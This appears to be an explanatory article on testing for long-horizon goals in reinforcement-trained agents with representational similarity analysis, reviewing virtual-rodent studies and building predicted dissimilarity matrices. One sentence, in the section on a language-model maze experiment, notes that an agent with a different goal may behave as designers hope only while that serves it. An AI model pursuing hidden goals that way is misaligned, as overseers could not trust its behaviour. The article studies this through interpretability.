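# Representational similarity analysis as a test for long-horizon goals in reinforcement-trained agents

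## Agents, activations and the question about goals

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares what different systems encode. An investigator puts each system through a set of situations, records its internal activity in each one, and tabulates how much every pair of activity patterns differs. The investigator then compares these tables across systems instead of comparing the raw activity. Neuroscientists introduced the method in 2008 to relate brain recordings to computer models. Researchers have since applied it to artificial neural networks, including some trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), such as the controller of a simulated rodent.

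For networks that act, the method bears on whether the network represents a goal. A simulated animal that reliably walks to water it cannot yet see may have network activity that represents the water. Alternatively, its activity may represent only responses to the scene in front of it, each of which triggers the next step, and the animal reaches the water because training shaped that sequence. The animal's behavior can look identical in both cases.

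### The agent and its reward

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation of the environment's state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes and remembers. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, so the return from time *t* is

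$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

and the value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 waits at the end of the task. An agent that needs 15 steps to get there earns 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that needs 17 earns 0.84, which is a mild incentive to hurry. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts.

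As a rule of thumb, a discount factor of γ = 1 − 1/*T* gives the agent a horizon of about *T* steps. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of roughly two seconds. A reward one minute away is 600 steps away, so its value is multiplied by 0.95⁶⁰⁰, which is less than a trillionth. If such an agent does head for something a minute away, smaller rewards along the route probably explain its behavior, rather than the thing at the end.

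Many agents learn with two components. The actor is the policy; the critic estimates value, and its estimates serve to grade the actor's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the arrangement to a pole-balancing system of 1983, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it at the core of many current training algorithms. After each step the critic computes an error,

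$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where *V* is its estimate of value. Suppose the critic rates the current state at 2.0, and an action earns nothing at once but leads to a state that the critic rates at 3.0. With γ = 0.9 the error is 0 + 2.7 − 2.0 = 0.7. The action went better than expected, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat it and the critic raises its rating of the earlier state.

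Researchers have to make clear whether their recordings came from the actor or the critic. The critic is trained to predict future reward, so its activity will tend to follow future reward whether or not the actor encodes a destination. A value also doesn't identify a destination, because two water bowls that give the same reward and are equally far away have the same value.

### Memory for what is out of view

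Many places in a building can look alike but require different actions. An agent whose policy depends only on the current observation has to treat them the same way. Storing the last few observations helps until the relevant one is no longer stored. A recurrent network avoids this limit by feeding its activity from one step into the next, so an observation from long ago can still affect what the agent does.

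*Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) tested whether an agent could remember a cue while moving through a T-shaped maze. At the foot of the maze, a "road sign" (the input 011 or 110) indicates whether the reward lies to the north or the south. Every square in the corridor that follows gives the input 101, and the junction always gives 010. The correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong one a reward of -0.1. Bakker used a long short-term memory network, a recurrent network with gates that control what enters and leaves its memory cells, and trained it ten times at each of several corridor lengths from 5 to 70 squares. A run succeeded if the agent turned correctly in more than 80% of episodes, with some randomness still in its choice of actions. All ten runs succeeded at every length up to 50 squares, and the success rate fell gradually beyond that. A simpler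 recurrent network failed at much shorter lengths.

The junction looks the same in both kinds of episode, so whatever determines which way the agent turns must be in the network's recurrent activity, where an investigator can look for it.

### A table in place of the units

Two such agents that started from different random weights may or may not solve the maze in the same way internally. We can't find out by comparing their networks unit by unit, because unit 7 of one network doesn't correspond to unit 7 of the other, and the networks may not have the same number of units.

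Neuroscientists had faced a harder version of this problem. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computer models against brain data, but nobody could say which unit of a model corresponded to which cell, let alone to which voxel (a small block of tissue measured by functional MRI). They proposed computing, within each system, how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differed, and comparing systems only through those differences. The resulting table has one row and one column per stimulus, so tables from different systems line up even when their units do not. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early application that used the same pictures of animate and inanimate objects with people in a scanner and with monkeys whose cells were recorded directly. The two tables had the same rows, so they could be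 compared even though no one could have paired human voxels with monkey neurons.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat such a dissimilarity matrix as a record of which distinctions a population of neurons keeps and which it drops. A small invented case from Bakker's maze shows how this works. It has three test states, one network with two units and another with three:

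| State | Position | Sign at the start | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | corridor | north | 3, 0 | 1, 1, 4 |
| Q | corridor | south | 0, 4 | 1, 5, 1 |
| R | junction | north | 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The activations have little in common, and one unit of network B never changes at all. But if dissimilarity is the straight-line distance between two patterns (one of several possible measures), both networks yield the same matrix:

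| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **Q** | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **R** | 3 | 4 | 0 |

P and Q offer the same view and call for the same move, one more step along the corridor, and yet they are the most dissimilar pair. P and R differ in view and in the move they call for but share a destination, and they are the closest pair. Neither the current view nor the next action could produce that ordering. The destination could. Unfortunately so could a bare memory of the sign, since sign and destination go together in every episode, and three numbers are thin evidence for anything. (Fifty states would give 1,225.)

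### Goals and reactive features

A long-horizon goal is an outcome many steps away that the agent's internal state distinguishes from other outcomes and that guides the agent's actions until the agent reaches it. A reactive feature is a property of the current input, or of the action it calls for, that a network can encode without representing any later outcome.

A commuter who turns left at the church every morning may do so because the office lies that way, or because seeing the church has come to trigger a left turn. The two cases look the same until the office moves across town, when the goal-directed commuter takes a new route and the habitual one still goes to the old building. The same ambiguity arises in Bakker's maze if the road sign at the start of the corridor is repeated at the junction. An agent that remembers its destination along the corridor will then make the same turns as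 an agent with no memory that reacts to the second sign, and both can score perfectly.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, generalise the commuter's case. They argue that goals steer behaviour towards whatever would bring the outcome about, and that goals combine with other goals and with knowledge of the world. Someone who wants to avoid injury while training for a marathon, and who learns that regular stretching helps, will start to stretch. A habit lacks this flexibility. Experimenters test for it by moving the water in a maze that a rat already knows. If the rat stops going to the old spot after very little retraining, they take that as evidence of a goal. Abel and Ho do not present their two properties as necessary and sufficient conditions, so the properties work better as a standard for comparison than as a definition. Activity that differs between two destinations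 meets only part of that standard, because the same activity should also lead to different actions when the route changes.

The reward function does not settle the question of a trained agent's goals. In the standard formalism the reward function *is* the agent's goal, but Abel and Ho point out that a particular reward or value has no meaning by itself, since different numbers can express the same preferences. The reward function is also part of the training set-up, so whether the finished network contains anything that corresponds to it is an empirical question.

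An experiment with a language model shows how easy it is to confuse the two explanations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model move through small grid mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, which looks like the pursuit of a subgoal. They then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Only about 3% of moves in that maze were wrong, so the effect was weak. It was stronger in a maze with two equally short routes, where the model picked up a useless key in about two-thirds of runs and reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, against 75.5% in the same maze without the key. The model may therefore have fetched the key in the locked-door maze partly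 as a reaction to keys.

Changing an agent's task and watching how it behaves can evidently reveal a lot about its goals, but Arghal and colleagues see two reasons to look inside the agent as well. An agent that fails a test may have the goal but lack the skill to achieve it. An agent with a different goal may also behave as its designers hope for as long as doing so serves that goal.

### Present, usable, used

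Finding information about the destination in an agent's activations does not establish that the agent acts on it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three claims. Information about the destination is *present* if the activations differ in any reliable way between north episodes and south episodes, however complex the difference. It is *usable* if its format suits the parts of the network that would have to read it, which is commonly tested by checking whether a weighted sum of the activations recovers it. It is *used* if it causally affects what happens downstream.

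Neural signals can contain information that is hard to read out. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, but they need much further processing before a simple readout could extract it. Information can also be easy to read out but irrelevant to the task, as the texture of the maze walls might be in the brain of a rat looking for food.

Baker and colleagues classify RSA as a test of whether information is usable. The distances between activity patterns are enough to predict how well a weighted sum could separate any two groups of the test states, so a dissimilarity matrix carries information about format as well as content. But the matrix is a summary of correlations and does not show what later layers do with the activity. Baker and colleagues contrast RSA with "stitching", in which researchers feed one network's activity into the later layers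 of another and check whether performance holds up, so the result depends on how the receiving layers use the activity.

Even the modest claim that information is present requires care about which information it is. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green ones do not. A response to colour will look like a response to ripeness unless the test includes apples that are both ripe and green. The sign and the destination in Bakker's maze are confounded in the same way. Goals are a further difficulty because a goal need not correspond to anything in the agent's surroundings at the time, so the investigator has to assign one to each test state, and that label is already a hypothesis about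 the agent.

Pohl and colleagues hold that showing a system uses a pattern of activity requires causal evidence, and that the best such evidence comes from direct intervention. Their standard example is a 1990 experiment in which stimulating neurons tuned to one direction of motion biased monkeys' reports towards that direction. The equivalent for the maze agent would be to overwrite its "north" activity with "south" activity halfway down the corridor and see which way it turns. If it turned south, the agent would be using the pattern, but the pattern might still represent the sign it saw rather than the place it is going.

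## The virtual rodent studies and what their evidence for goals was

In 2019 researchers at DeepMind and Harvard built a simulated rat, trained a single network to control it in four tasks, and used RSA to compare the network's activity with the rat's movements. Two years later a second team, which shared one member with the first, compared the part of the network that processes images with networks of the same design that had learned other things. It concluded that the agent uses vision "to identify goals and plan longer term actions". Most of the support for that conclusion comes from an experiment in predicting actions, not from RSA.

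### Four tasks and no cue

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) modelled the animal's body on measurements of laboratory rats and placed it in a physics simulator. At every step the network controls 38 degrees of freedom, the independent ways the body can move. It receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image from a camera on the head, and proprioception, the sense of the body's own position and motion, which here includes joint angles and speeds, contact at the paws and which way is up.

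One network had to learn all four tasks:

| Task | What the rat must do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps run | Run along a corridor and jump over gaps | For moving at a target speed |
| Maze forage | Find and collect blue orbs in a maze | At each orb |
| Bowl escape | Climb out of a hilly, bowl-shaped region | In proportion to distance from the centre |
| Two-tap | Touch an orb with a forepaw, then again 800 milliseconds later (give or take 100) | At the first touch and at a well-timed second one |

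The agent received no task label, so it had to work out which task it was in from what it saw. The tasks also differ in how much they require a long horizon. In the corridor and the bowl, progress brings reward almost immediately, so an agent that cared only about the next second or two could learn a good deal. In the maze, an orb around two corners gives no reward until the agent reaches it.

The agent's visual encoder, a small convolutional network, turns each image into a list of features, and another small network does the same for the body signals. Both feed a recurrent module called the core, which was trained through the critic's task of estimating value. The core's output goes to the policy module, a stack of one to three recurrent layers that chooses the action, but the policy's learning signal did not flow back into the core. The policy also receives the image features and body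 signals directly.

### Movements in the policy, tasks in the core

Merel and colleagues recorded 25 trials of each task for each version of the network. Activity in the core typically fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds, and activity in the policy over less than a second. The researchers thought the slow activity likely represented context and reward.

RSA needs a list of separate situations to compare, but a rat's movement is continuous. The team described the movement in eight ways, including joint angles, the forces at the joints, and posture combined with motion. For each description, they sorted every moment of the recordings into 50 clusters of similar moments. They averaged the network's activity within each cluster, tabulated how similar each pair of averages was, and made a matching table for the movements. They then used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a normalised measure of agreement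 between two such tables, to score how well each layer reflected each description.

The policy layers reflected fast movement better than the core did. The core's activity agreed moderately with movement, and more with slow features than with fast ones. In networks with three policy layers, the first layer reflected slow features more strongly and the last reflected fast ones more strongly, which looks like a hierarchy running from behaviour down to muscle. The hierarchy was loose, because even the last layer did not strongly encode forces or the details of movement.

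None of the eight descriptions was a destination, so the analysis could show that the core reflects slow movement but had no table of goals to compare the core with. Averaging within clusters would also have removed some of the evidence of goals. If a cluster contains some gallops towards an orb on the left and others towards an orb on the right, its average blends the two.

A comparison across tasks bears more directly on the question of goals. The team took the clusters that occurred in both of two tasks and tested whether a layer arranged them the same way in each. The last policy layer did so for the maze and two-tap, and for the corridor and the maze, but the core did not. The policy layer's result is what one would expect if the network reuses the same running and turning in different tasks. When the team plotted the activity in two dimensions, the core's patterns for the four tasks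 were separate, while the policy's overlapped.

The same movement went with different core activity depending on the task, which rules out a core that merely encodes movement. But the tasks differ in scenery, in how reward arrives, and in what the rat is after, and any of these could separate the patterns. Merel and colleagues also found slow, rotating patterns of core activity in the maze that correlated with reaching an orb and with discovering a new one. Seeing an orb raises the reward the rat can expect, and the core was trained to estimate expected reward, so these patterns could reflect that estimate.

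### Silencing and activating units

Merel and colleagues then intervened on the networks of two agents trained on the two-tap task, which habitually reached the orb by rearing or making a spinning jump. They ranked units by how much their activity changed during these movements and then, between the first and second taps, held groups of units at their mean value.

Silencing 64 of the 128 units in the last policy layer disrupted the spinning jump. When the team silenced core units instead, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. Across several group sizes, silencing core units reduced the number of successful trials less than silencing policy units did.

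The researchers also tried the reverse, overwriting units with the average activity recorded while the rat performed a chosen movement. In the policy, this sometimes produced an extra spin in the middle of the two-tap task. It worked more reliably in layers nearer the motor output and depended on the rat's posture at the time. In the core, it rarely produced spins but did produce sporadic dashes, which resembled the way many of the agents search the maze.

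The missed jumps fit the idea that the core helps to aim behaviour at objects, but they are weak evidence about long-horizon goals. Holding a unit at its mean removes all the information it carried, whether that was the orb's position, the time since the first tap or the expected reward. The team had also chosen the units for their relation to movement, and the second tap was less than a second away. The dashes are more interesting because they suggest that core activity can shift the rat from one style of behaviour to another. But a network that only recognises its task and switches style to match would respond in the same way.

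### The same encoder with eight kinds of training

In *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*, Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021) wanted instead to know how far a network's representation of images depends on what it learns to do with them. They compared the trained rat's visual encoder with encoders of identical architecture that learned from images of the same four tasks. They trained each kind of comparison encoder three times from different starting weights, and also included untrained networks with random weights.

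The last column of the table below gives the number of principal components needed to account for 85% of the variance in activity at the encoder's last layer. Principal components are the independent directions along which a layer's activity varies most. Fractions are averages over the three copies.

| Encoder | What it learned to do | Components at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Predict the reward that follows an image | 1.33 |
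| Task | Say which of the four tasks an image comes from | 4.33 |
| Orientation | Predict the body's orientation | 3.67 |
| All three | Do all of the above | 7 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruct the image | 10.67 |
| Variational autoencoder | Reconstruct the image from a noisy code | 8 |
| Contrastive | Say whether two images are consecutive | 5.33 |
| Reinforcement | Serve the rat's value estimates and actions | 22 |

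For the RSA, Lindsay and colleagues gave every network the same 2,048 images, 512 from each task, and recorded activity in four layers, R1 to R4. The dissimilarity of two images was 1 minus the correlation between the activity patterns they produced, so 0 means perfectly correlated patterns and 1 means uncorrelated ones. They then compared the dissimilarity matrices across networks, using both a rank correlation and a measure equivalent to CKA.

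Copies of the same kind of network gave nearly the same matrix. Networks trained differently agreed well at R1 but much less at R4, where many agreements were near zero. On average, the reinforcement-trained encoder resembled the others least, particularly at R1 to R3. Its best matches at R1, R3 and R4 included the task classifier, followed mainly by the network that did all three supervised jobs. The authors took this to mean that the agent had learned, at least implicitly, to use its encoder to identify the task.

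The choice of images made that comparison depend heavily on task identity. With 512 images from each of four tasks, there are 2,096,128 pairs, and about three quarters of them (1,572,864) join images from different tasks. Any two networks that separate the tasks in similar ways will therefore agree on much of the matrix. The untrained networks also resembled the trained ones fairly closely in the earlier layers, so the architecture and the images alone account for some of the agreement.

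To find out how the reinforcement-trained encoder differed, the team measured how selective its units were. For a unit with responses $r_i$ to $n$ images, they computed

$$s = \frac{n - A}{n - 1}, \qquad \text{where } A = \frac{(r_1 + \dots + r_n)^2}{r_1^2 + \dots + r_n^2}$$

With four images, a unit that responds 4, 0, 0, 0 scores 1, one that responds 2, 2, 0, 0 scores 0.67, and one that responds equally to all four scores 0. Units in the reinforcement-trained encoder scored higher than those in the other networks, particularly at R3 and R4. From R2 onwards, the encoder gave almost every image its own pattern, and the patterns for most pairs of images had a correlation near zero or below.

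Sparseness of this kind helps to distinguish visual situations, and Lindsay and colleagues suggested that 22 components may be crucial for controlling a complicated body over a range of environments and timescales. Neither property is evidence for goals in particular, since a purely reactive agent with many different reactions would also have to distinguish many situations. The untrained encoders also had many components at the last layer, so Lindsay and colleagues inferred that the other kinds of training had reduced the number. Part of the contrast may therefore arise because reinforcement learning did not reduce it. The training procedures also differed. The comparison networks all learned with a penalty on large weights and for a fixed number of passes through the images, whereas the rat's encoder came already trained from a different training system.

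The team also compared the networks with recordings from five visual areas in mice that had viewed natural scenes. Layer R2 of the reinforcement-trained encoder gave the best average match in all five areas, although some individual contrastive networks did better. The result shows a similarity to mouse vision, but that similarity may have nothing to do with goals.

### From poor action prediction to goals

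The claim about goals came from a check on why the encoder had 22 components. Lindsay and colleagues wondered whether it had so many simply because it helps choose actions with 38 dimensions. If so, an encoder trained to predict those actions should have a similar number of components. To test this, they trained networks to predict the recorded action for each image.

With images alone, the network copied the rat's actions very poorly. The team then added a second branch for proprioception and let the network combine the two. Its predictions improved greatly, but it had learned to reduce the activity of its visual branch to zero, and it predicted almost as well when the researchers blanked out the images. A network given only body signals did about as well, with an r² (the share of the variance in actions that its predictions accounted for) of around 0.4. A readout trained on the rat's own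 encoder also predicted actions poorly.

From these results to a claim about goals the argument runs as follows:

1. Neither a single image nor an image combined with body signals gives any useful help in predicting the next action beyond what the body signals provide.
2. The agent therefore does not use vision to control its immediate actions.
3. But the agent does need vision. The tasks are impossible to identify or perform well without it, and body signals leave about 60% of the variance in actions unexplained.
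4. Vision must therefore influence behaviour over longer times, through the recurrent layers.
5. What it does there is identify goals and plan longer-term actions.

This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on ruling out the alternatives. The results support the claim that a single image is a poor predictor of joint commands on average, but they don't establish that vision plays no part in immediate control. The r² is averaged over 38 dimensions and all the recorded moments. Most of those moments are presumably ordinary running and climbing, when the position of the limbs largely determines their next movement. A decision to take off at the edge of a gap may last only a few frames and still determine whether the rat succeeds, and a network could fail to predict it with almost no drop in its average score.

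There is some reason to think such moments exist. The images came from a public collection that Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues (2020) assembled in *RL Unplugged* for training agents from recorded behaviour. Their own networks had recurrent layers for the maze, the bowl and two-tap, but not for the corridor with gaps, so in the corridor the only visual input they could use to choose an action was the current image.

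The unexplained 60% is weaker evidence than it looks. Gulcehre and colleagues generated the data for each rodent task with five training methods and recorded entire training runs, including the clumsy early attempts. They then cut the number of successful episodes by two-thirds. In these data, the same posture can lead to different actions merely because different policies controlled the rodent.

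An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the records mix two blind policies. In one posture, the first policy sets a joint to 1 and the second sets it to 3. In another posture, they set it to 3 and 5. The best prediction from posture is 2 for the first and 4 for the second, which is wrong by 1 every time. The settings have a variance of 2 and the errors a variance of 1, so r² is 0.5. The unexplained half of the variance comes entirely from the difference between the policies, since neither can see.

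Randomness has a similar effect, because the rat's policy draws each action from a probability distribution and no predictor can recover the draw. A network given only one moment at a time would also lack the policy's memory of its own recent movements. So the low r² doesn't show that vision explains the remaining variance. The design of the tasks supports step 3 better, because a rat that can't see has no way to find an orb.

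### Recognising the task, remembering, or expecting reward

Even if vision works mainly through the recurrent layers, it could serve several functions there other than representing a distant outcome.

One explanation is that the rat recognises the task. It might see maze walls, settle into a foraging style for the rest of the episode, and within that style follow simple rules such as "turn towards anything blue". Its recognition of the maze would last for many seconds and affect every action, but would not represent any particular orb. This explanation fits the encoder's resemblance to the task classifier, the separation of the tasks in the core, and the searching dashes that followed core activation. It also explains why, in the second study's RSA, the later layers of the rat's encoder began to resemble the matrix of actions, although the same encoder predicted individual actions badly.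 If both the encoder's patterns and the rat's movements differ from task to task, that alone will make the two matrices partly agree.

Memory of what has already happened could also explain these results, as it could with Bakker's road sign. The two-tap task requires the rat to wait 800 milliseconds after the first tap, and Merel and colleagues found that core and policy units peaked one after another, evenly spread over the interval, as they would in a timer. A timer that started at the first tap could trigger the second without any representation of the reward to come. In the maze, remembering that it had just left a dead end would improve the rat's search whether or not it had a destination.

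Value is harder to dismiss than either, because the encoder feeds a core that was trained directly to estimate future reward. A simple readout of the encoder also predicted reward relatively well. An encoder that supports value estimates would be useful over long timescales and of little use for predicting the next joint command, which matches what Lindsay and colleagues observed. Their reward network was not among the encoder's closest matches, but it predicted the reward that came right after an image (with small rewards added for the frames leading up to an orb), which is different from value. The 22 components don't exclude value either, because computing even a single number across a corridor, a maze, a bowl and an open field may take many visual features.

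The rat may still have goals, particularly in the maze, where keeping track of an orb that has gone out of view seems to earn reward. But each task had its own scenery, reward schedule and kind of outcome, so a representation of any one of these would look like a representation of the others.

### What a visual encoder can hold

The second study has a more basic limitation because it examined the agent's visual encoder, which has no memory. The same image always produces the same pattern of activity. If a rat stands in a maze corridor on its way to an orb on the left, and later stands in the same spot with the same view on its way to an orb on the right, the encoder's activity is identical both times and the dissimilarity is zero. In the invented table for Bakker's maze, states P and Q would be indistinguishable.

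An encoder can therefore register a goal that is visible in the current frame and supply features that help later layers choose and keep one, but it cannot hold a goal that is out of sight. If the rat holds such goals, they are in the recurrent layers, and Lindsay and colleagues used only the weights of the visual encoder.

The authors acknowledged that studying one module of a larger system in isolation "will provide only limited understanding of its function", and that a full account would require a much more extensive look at how the encoder affects the modules after it, especially longer-term activity in the recurrent layers. They are also more cautious in the abstract than in the results section, suggesting only that the representations "may arise in order to guide long-term behavior and goal-seeking".

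Even the claim about the encoder would have been stronger with more than one reinforcement-trained network. Every other kind of network had three copies, which agreed closely, so it is plausible that a second virtual rat would have produced a similar matrix. But a reinforcement-trained agent generates its own training images as it explores, and two rats that explored differently might have ended up with different encoders.

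The other missing comparison, which matters more for goals, is a network trained by reinforcement on the same tasks with a short horizon, for example with a discount factor so low that only the next second counted. Without it, we cannot tell whether the sparse, many-sided representation comes from pursuing distant rewards or from reinforcement learning in general. The action-copying network might have served as a rough substitute, since it learned only to react. But it had stopped using its visual branch, so it had no reactive visual representation to compare with the rat's.

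Later work on the virtual rodent did examine the recurrent layers, but to study movement. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained the agent to imitate freely moving rats and compared its activity with recordings from the animals' brains. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), the agent's networks fitted activity in motor cortex and dorsal striatum better than alternative models did. The team has since corrected the paper and reanalysed the data, after finding a bug that had dropped some of the recorded spikes. However, an agent that imitates a recording gets its next target from that recording, so it does not have to keep track of a distant destination. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) describes a refined version of the rodent's body, still with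 38 degrees of freedom.

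## Writing each hypothesis as a predicted dissimilarity matrix

Networks that learn different things will nearly always differ somewhere. So the differences that Lindsay and colleagues found between the virtual rat's encoder and the others are evidence about goals only if someone has predicted beforehand which images a goal-pursuing network should represent differently but a reacting network should not.

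A predicted matrix is the dissimilarity matrix a network would show if it encoded only one named thing, such as the goal or the next action. The investigator writes one for each rival hypothesis and checks that the predicted matrices differ from one another before comparing any of them with the matrix measured from the network.

### A corridor with two arms

Suppose an agent sees a cue that names arm A or arm B. The cue disappears, and the agent walks through positions 1, 2 and 3. It turns only at position 3, left for A and right for B. The three positions look different from one another, but each looks the same whether the cue named A or B. Entering the named arm gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

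The test states are A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3, where A2 means "at position 2 after a cue that named A". Six states make 15 pairs. For each hypothesis, a pair gets 0 if the two states share the property in question and 1 if they don't. With rows and columns in the order just given, the matrices for goal, next action and position are

$$D_{\text{goal}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&0&1&1&1\\1&1&1&0&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad
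D_{\text{action}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0&0&1\\1&1&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0&0&1\\1&1&1&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$$D_{\text{position}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0&1&1\\1&0&1&1&0&1\\1&1&0&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0&1&1\\1&0&1&1&0&1\\1&1&0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The position matrix also serves for the current view, since in this corridor two states look alike exactly when they share a position.

Across the 15 pairs, the correlation is −0.11 between the goal and action matrices, −0.41 between goal and position, and 0.27 between action and position. These correlations reflect how many 1s the matrices share. Goal and action each have a 1 for nine pairs. If the two were unrelated, we would expect them to share 9 × 9 / 15 = 5.4 1s, and they share five. We would expect 7.2 shared 1s both for goal and position, which share six, and for action and position, which share eight.

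These correlations are low enough to distinguish the hypotheses using the corridor states. If the goal and action matrices had correlated at 0.9, no result from these states could have strongly favoured one hypothesis over the other. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, made a similar check by counting the pairs of maze states that two predicted groupings shared.

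The negative correlations can be misleading. Suppose a network's dissimilarities equal the position matrix plus a quarter of the goal matrix. The network distinguishes the goals, but its correlation with the goal matrix is −0.11, the same as for a network that encodes only the next action. Comparing the network with the goal matrix alone would miss this goal information, so the comparison must also include the rival matrices.

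### The other candidates

For numerical properties, the predicted dissimilarity is the absolute difference between the two values. The table gives each candidate's rule and its predictions for three of the pairs, using a discount factor of 0.9.

| Candidate | Predicted dissimilarity of two states | A1–B1 | A1–A2 | A3–B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current view | 0 if they look the same, otherwise 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
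| Next action | 0 if the agent does the same thing next, otherwise 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Immediate reward | Difference in reward received there | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value | Difference in expected discounted reward | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Steps to the goal | Difference in number of steps left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal identity | 0 if they have the same destination, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Successor representation | Distance between lists of expected future visits | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.27 |

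For a body like the virtual rat's, graded versions of the first two rows make more sense because two camera images or two sets of joint commands can differ by a little or a lot. The action should be the one the agent takes, even where a better one exists, because the hypothesis is about what triggers this agent's behaviour. Value and steps to the goal likewise depend on the route the agent actually follows.

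Immediate reward can't be tested here. The agent receives no reward until it enters an arm, so every entry in the predicted matrix is zero, and a correlation with a constant matrix is undefined. Testing this hypothesis requires recording states that differ in immediate reward.

RSA can test the value and steps-to-goal hypotheses separately, but not against each other, because their predicted matrices are too similar. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.729 (0.9³), 0.81 (0.9²) and 0.9. These rise almost in a straight line, so the two matrices correlate at 0.998. With a discount factor of 0.5, they still correlate at 0.94.

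### Value and goal identity

A1 and B1 have the same value but different destinations, so only a network that encodes the destination will represent them differently. Over all 15 pairs, the value matrix and the goal matrix correlate at −0.32.

That separation depends on the two arms giving the same reward. If the reward is 2 in arm A and 1 in arm B, every A state has twice the value of the matching B state, and the correlation between the value and goal matrices rises from −0.32 to 0.92. A network that represented only whether the coming reward was large or small would then look very much like one that represented its destination. In a critic, value coding is the first explanation to suspect.

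Two states on the way to the same arm can also have quite different values if one is much nearer to it, so similarity can fall along the route even if the agent has kept its goal.

### Which states a goal groups together

The goal matrix above assumes that the agent's goal is a particular arm. But its goal may be to be rewarded, and the arm may only be the means to that reward in this episode.

In the account given in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025), this choice determines the whole matrix. Reinforcement learning usually takes the states as given and adds a reward function that specifies which are desirable. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon start with the goal and derive the states from it. They define a goal as a ranking of possible experiences (strictly, of probability distributions over sequences of observations and actions) and treat any that rank equally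 as a single "telic state". In their example, someone can walk to the park by any of six routes. If she only wants to get to the park, all six routes belong to one telic state. If she also wants a coffee on the way, the routes that pass her favourite café belong to one state and the rest to another.

Her first goal gives a predicted matrix of all zeros over the six routes, while her second gives two blocks with 1s between them, although the streets are the same. In the corridor, an agent whose only goal is the reward values successful trips to A and B equally, so the predicted dissimilarity between A1 and B1 is 0. If the goal is to reach arm A, it is 1.

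The reward-seeking agent still can't merge the two completely, because it has to turn left in one case and right in the other. Something in the network must carry the cue as far as position 3. This is consistent with a prediction by Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, which they call speculative, that equally good experiences look different at the sensorimotor level and become more alike at higher levels of processing. If they are right, a layer's failure to separate A1 from B1 is evidence against a representation of the arm in that layer, but an agent with the broader goal could have produced the same result.

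Behaviour can help decide which labels to use. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) applied this idea to rats that smelled an odour and then chose between two wells of sugar water. The amount or delay of the sugar water at each well changed from time to time. The researchers looked for the mixture of three preferences (for larger amounts, shorter delays and one side over the other) that best matched each rat's choices. The weights on amount and delay were higher than those for simulated random choices, but the weight on side was not. A goal matrix that grouped trials by left and right well would therefore probably have used the wrong labels for these rats. The analysis could not have detected a preference outside the three.

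### Where a state leads

The last row of the table describes a state by where the agent is likely to go from it. Peter Dayan introduced this description, called the successor representation, in 1993. It has the same form as value but adds up future visits instead of future rewards, with a separate total for each state the agent might visit (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive representations*).

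To compute it, let *T* be a table with one row and one column per state. The entry in row *s* and column *s′* is the probability that an agent in *s*, following its policy, will be in *s′* one step later. Multiplying *T* by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and so on. Discounting each further step by γ and adding everything up gives

$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}$$

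where *I*, the identity matrix, counts the visit the agent is making now. Row *s* of *M* lists the discounted number of visits to every state that the agent can expect from *s* onwards. Carvalho and colleagues use a variant that leaves out the present visit, *T*(*I* − γ*T*)⁻¹, which lowers every power of γ below by one.

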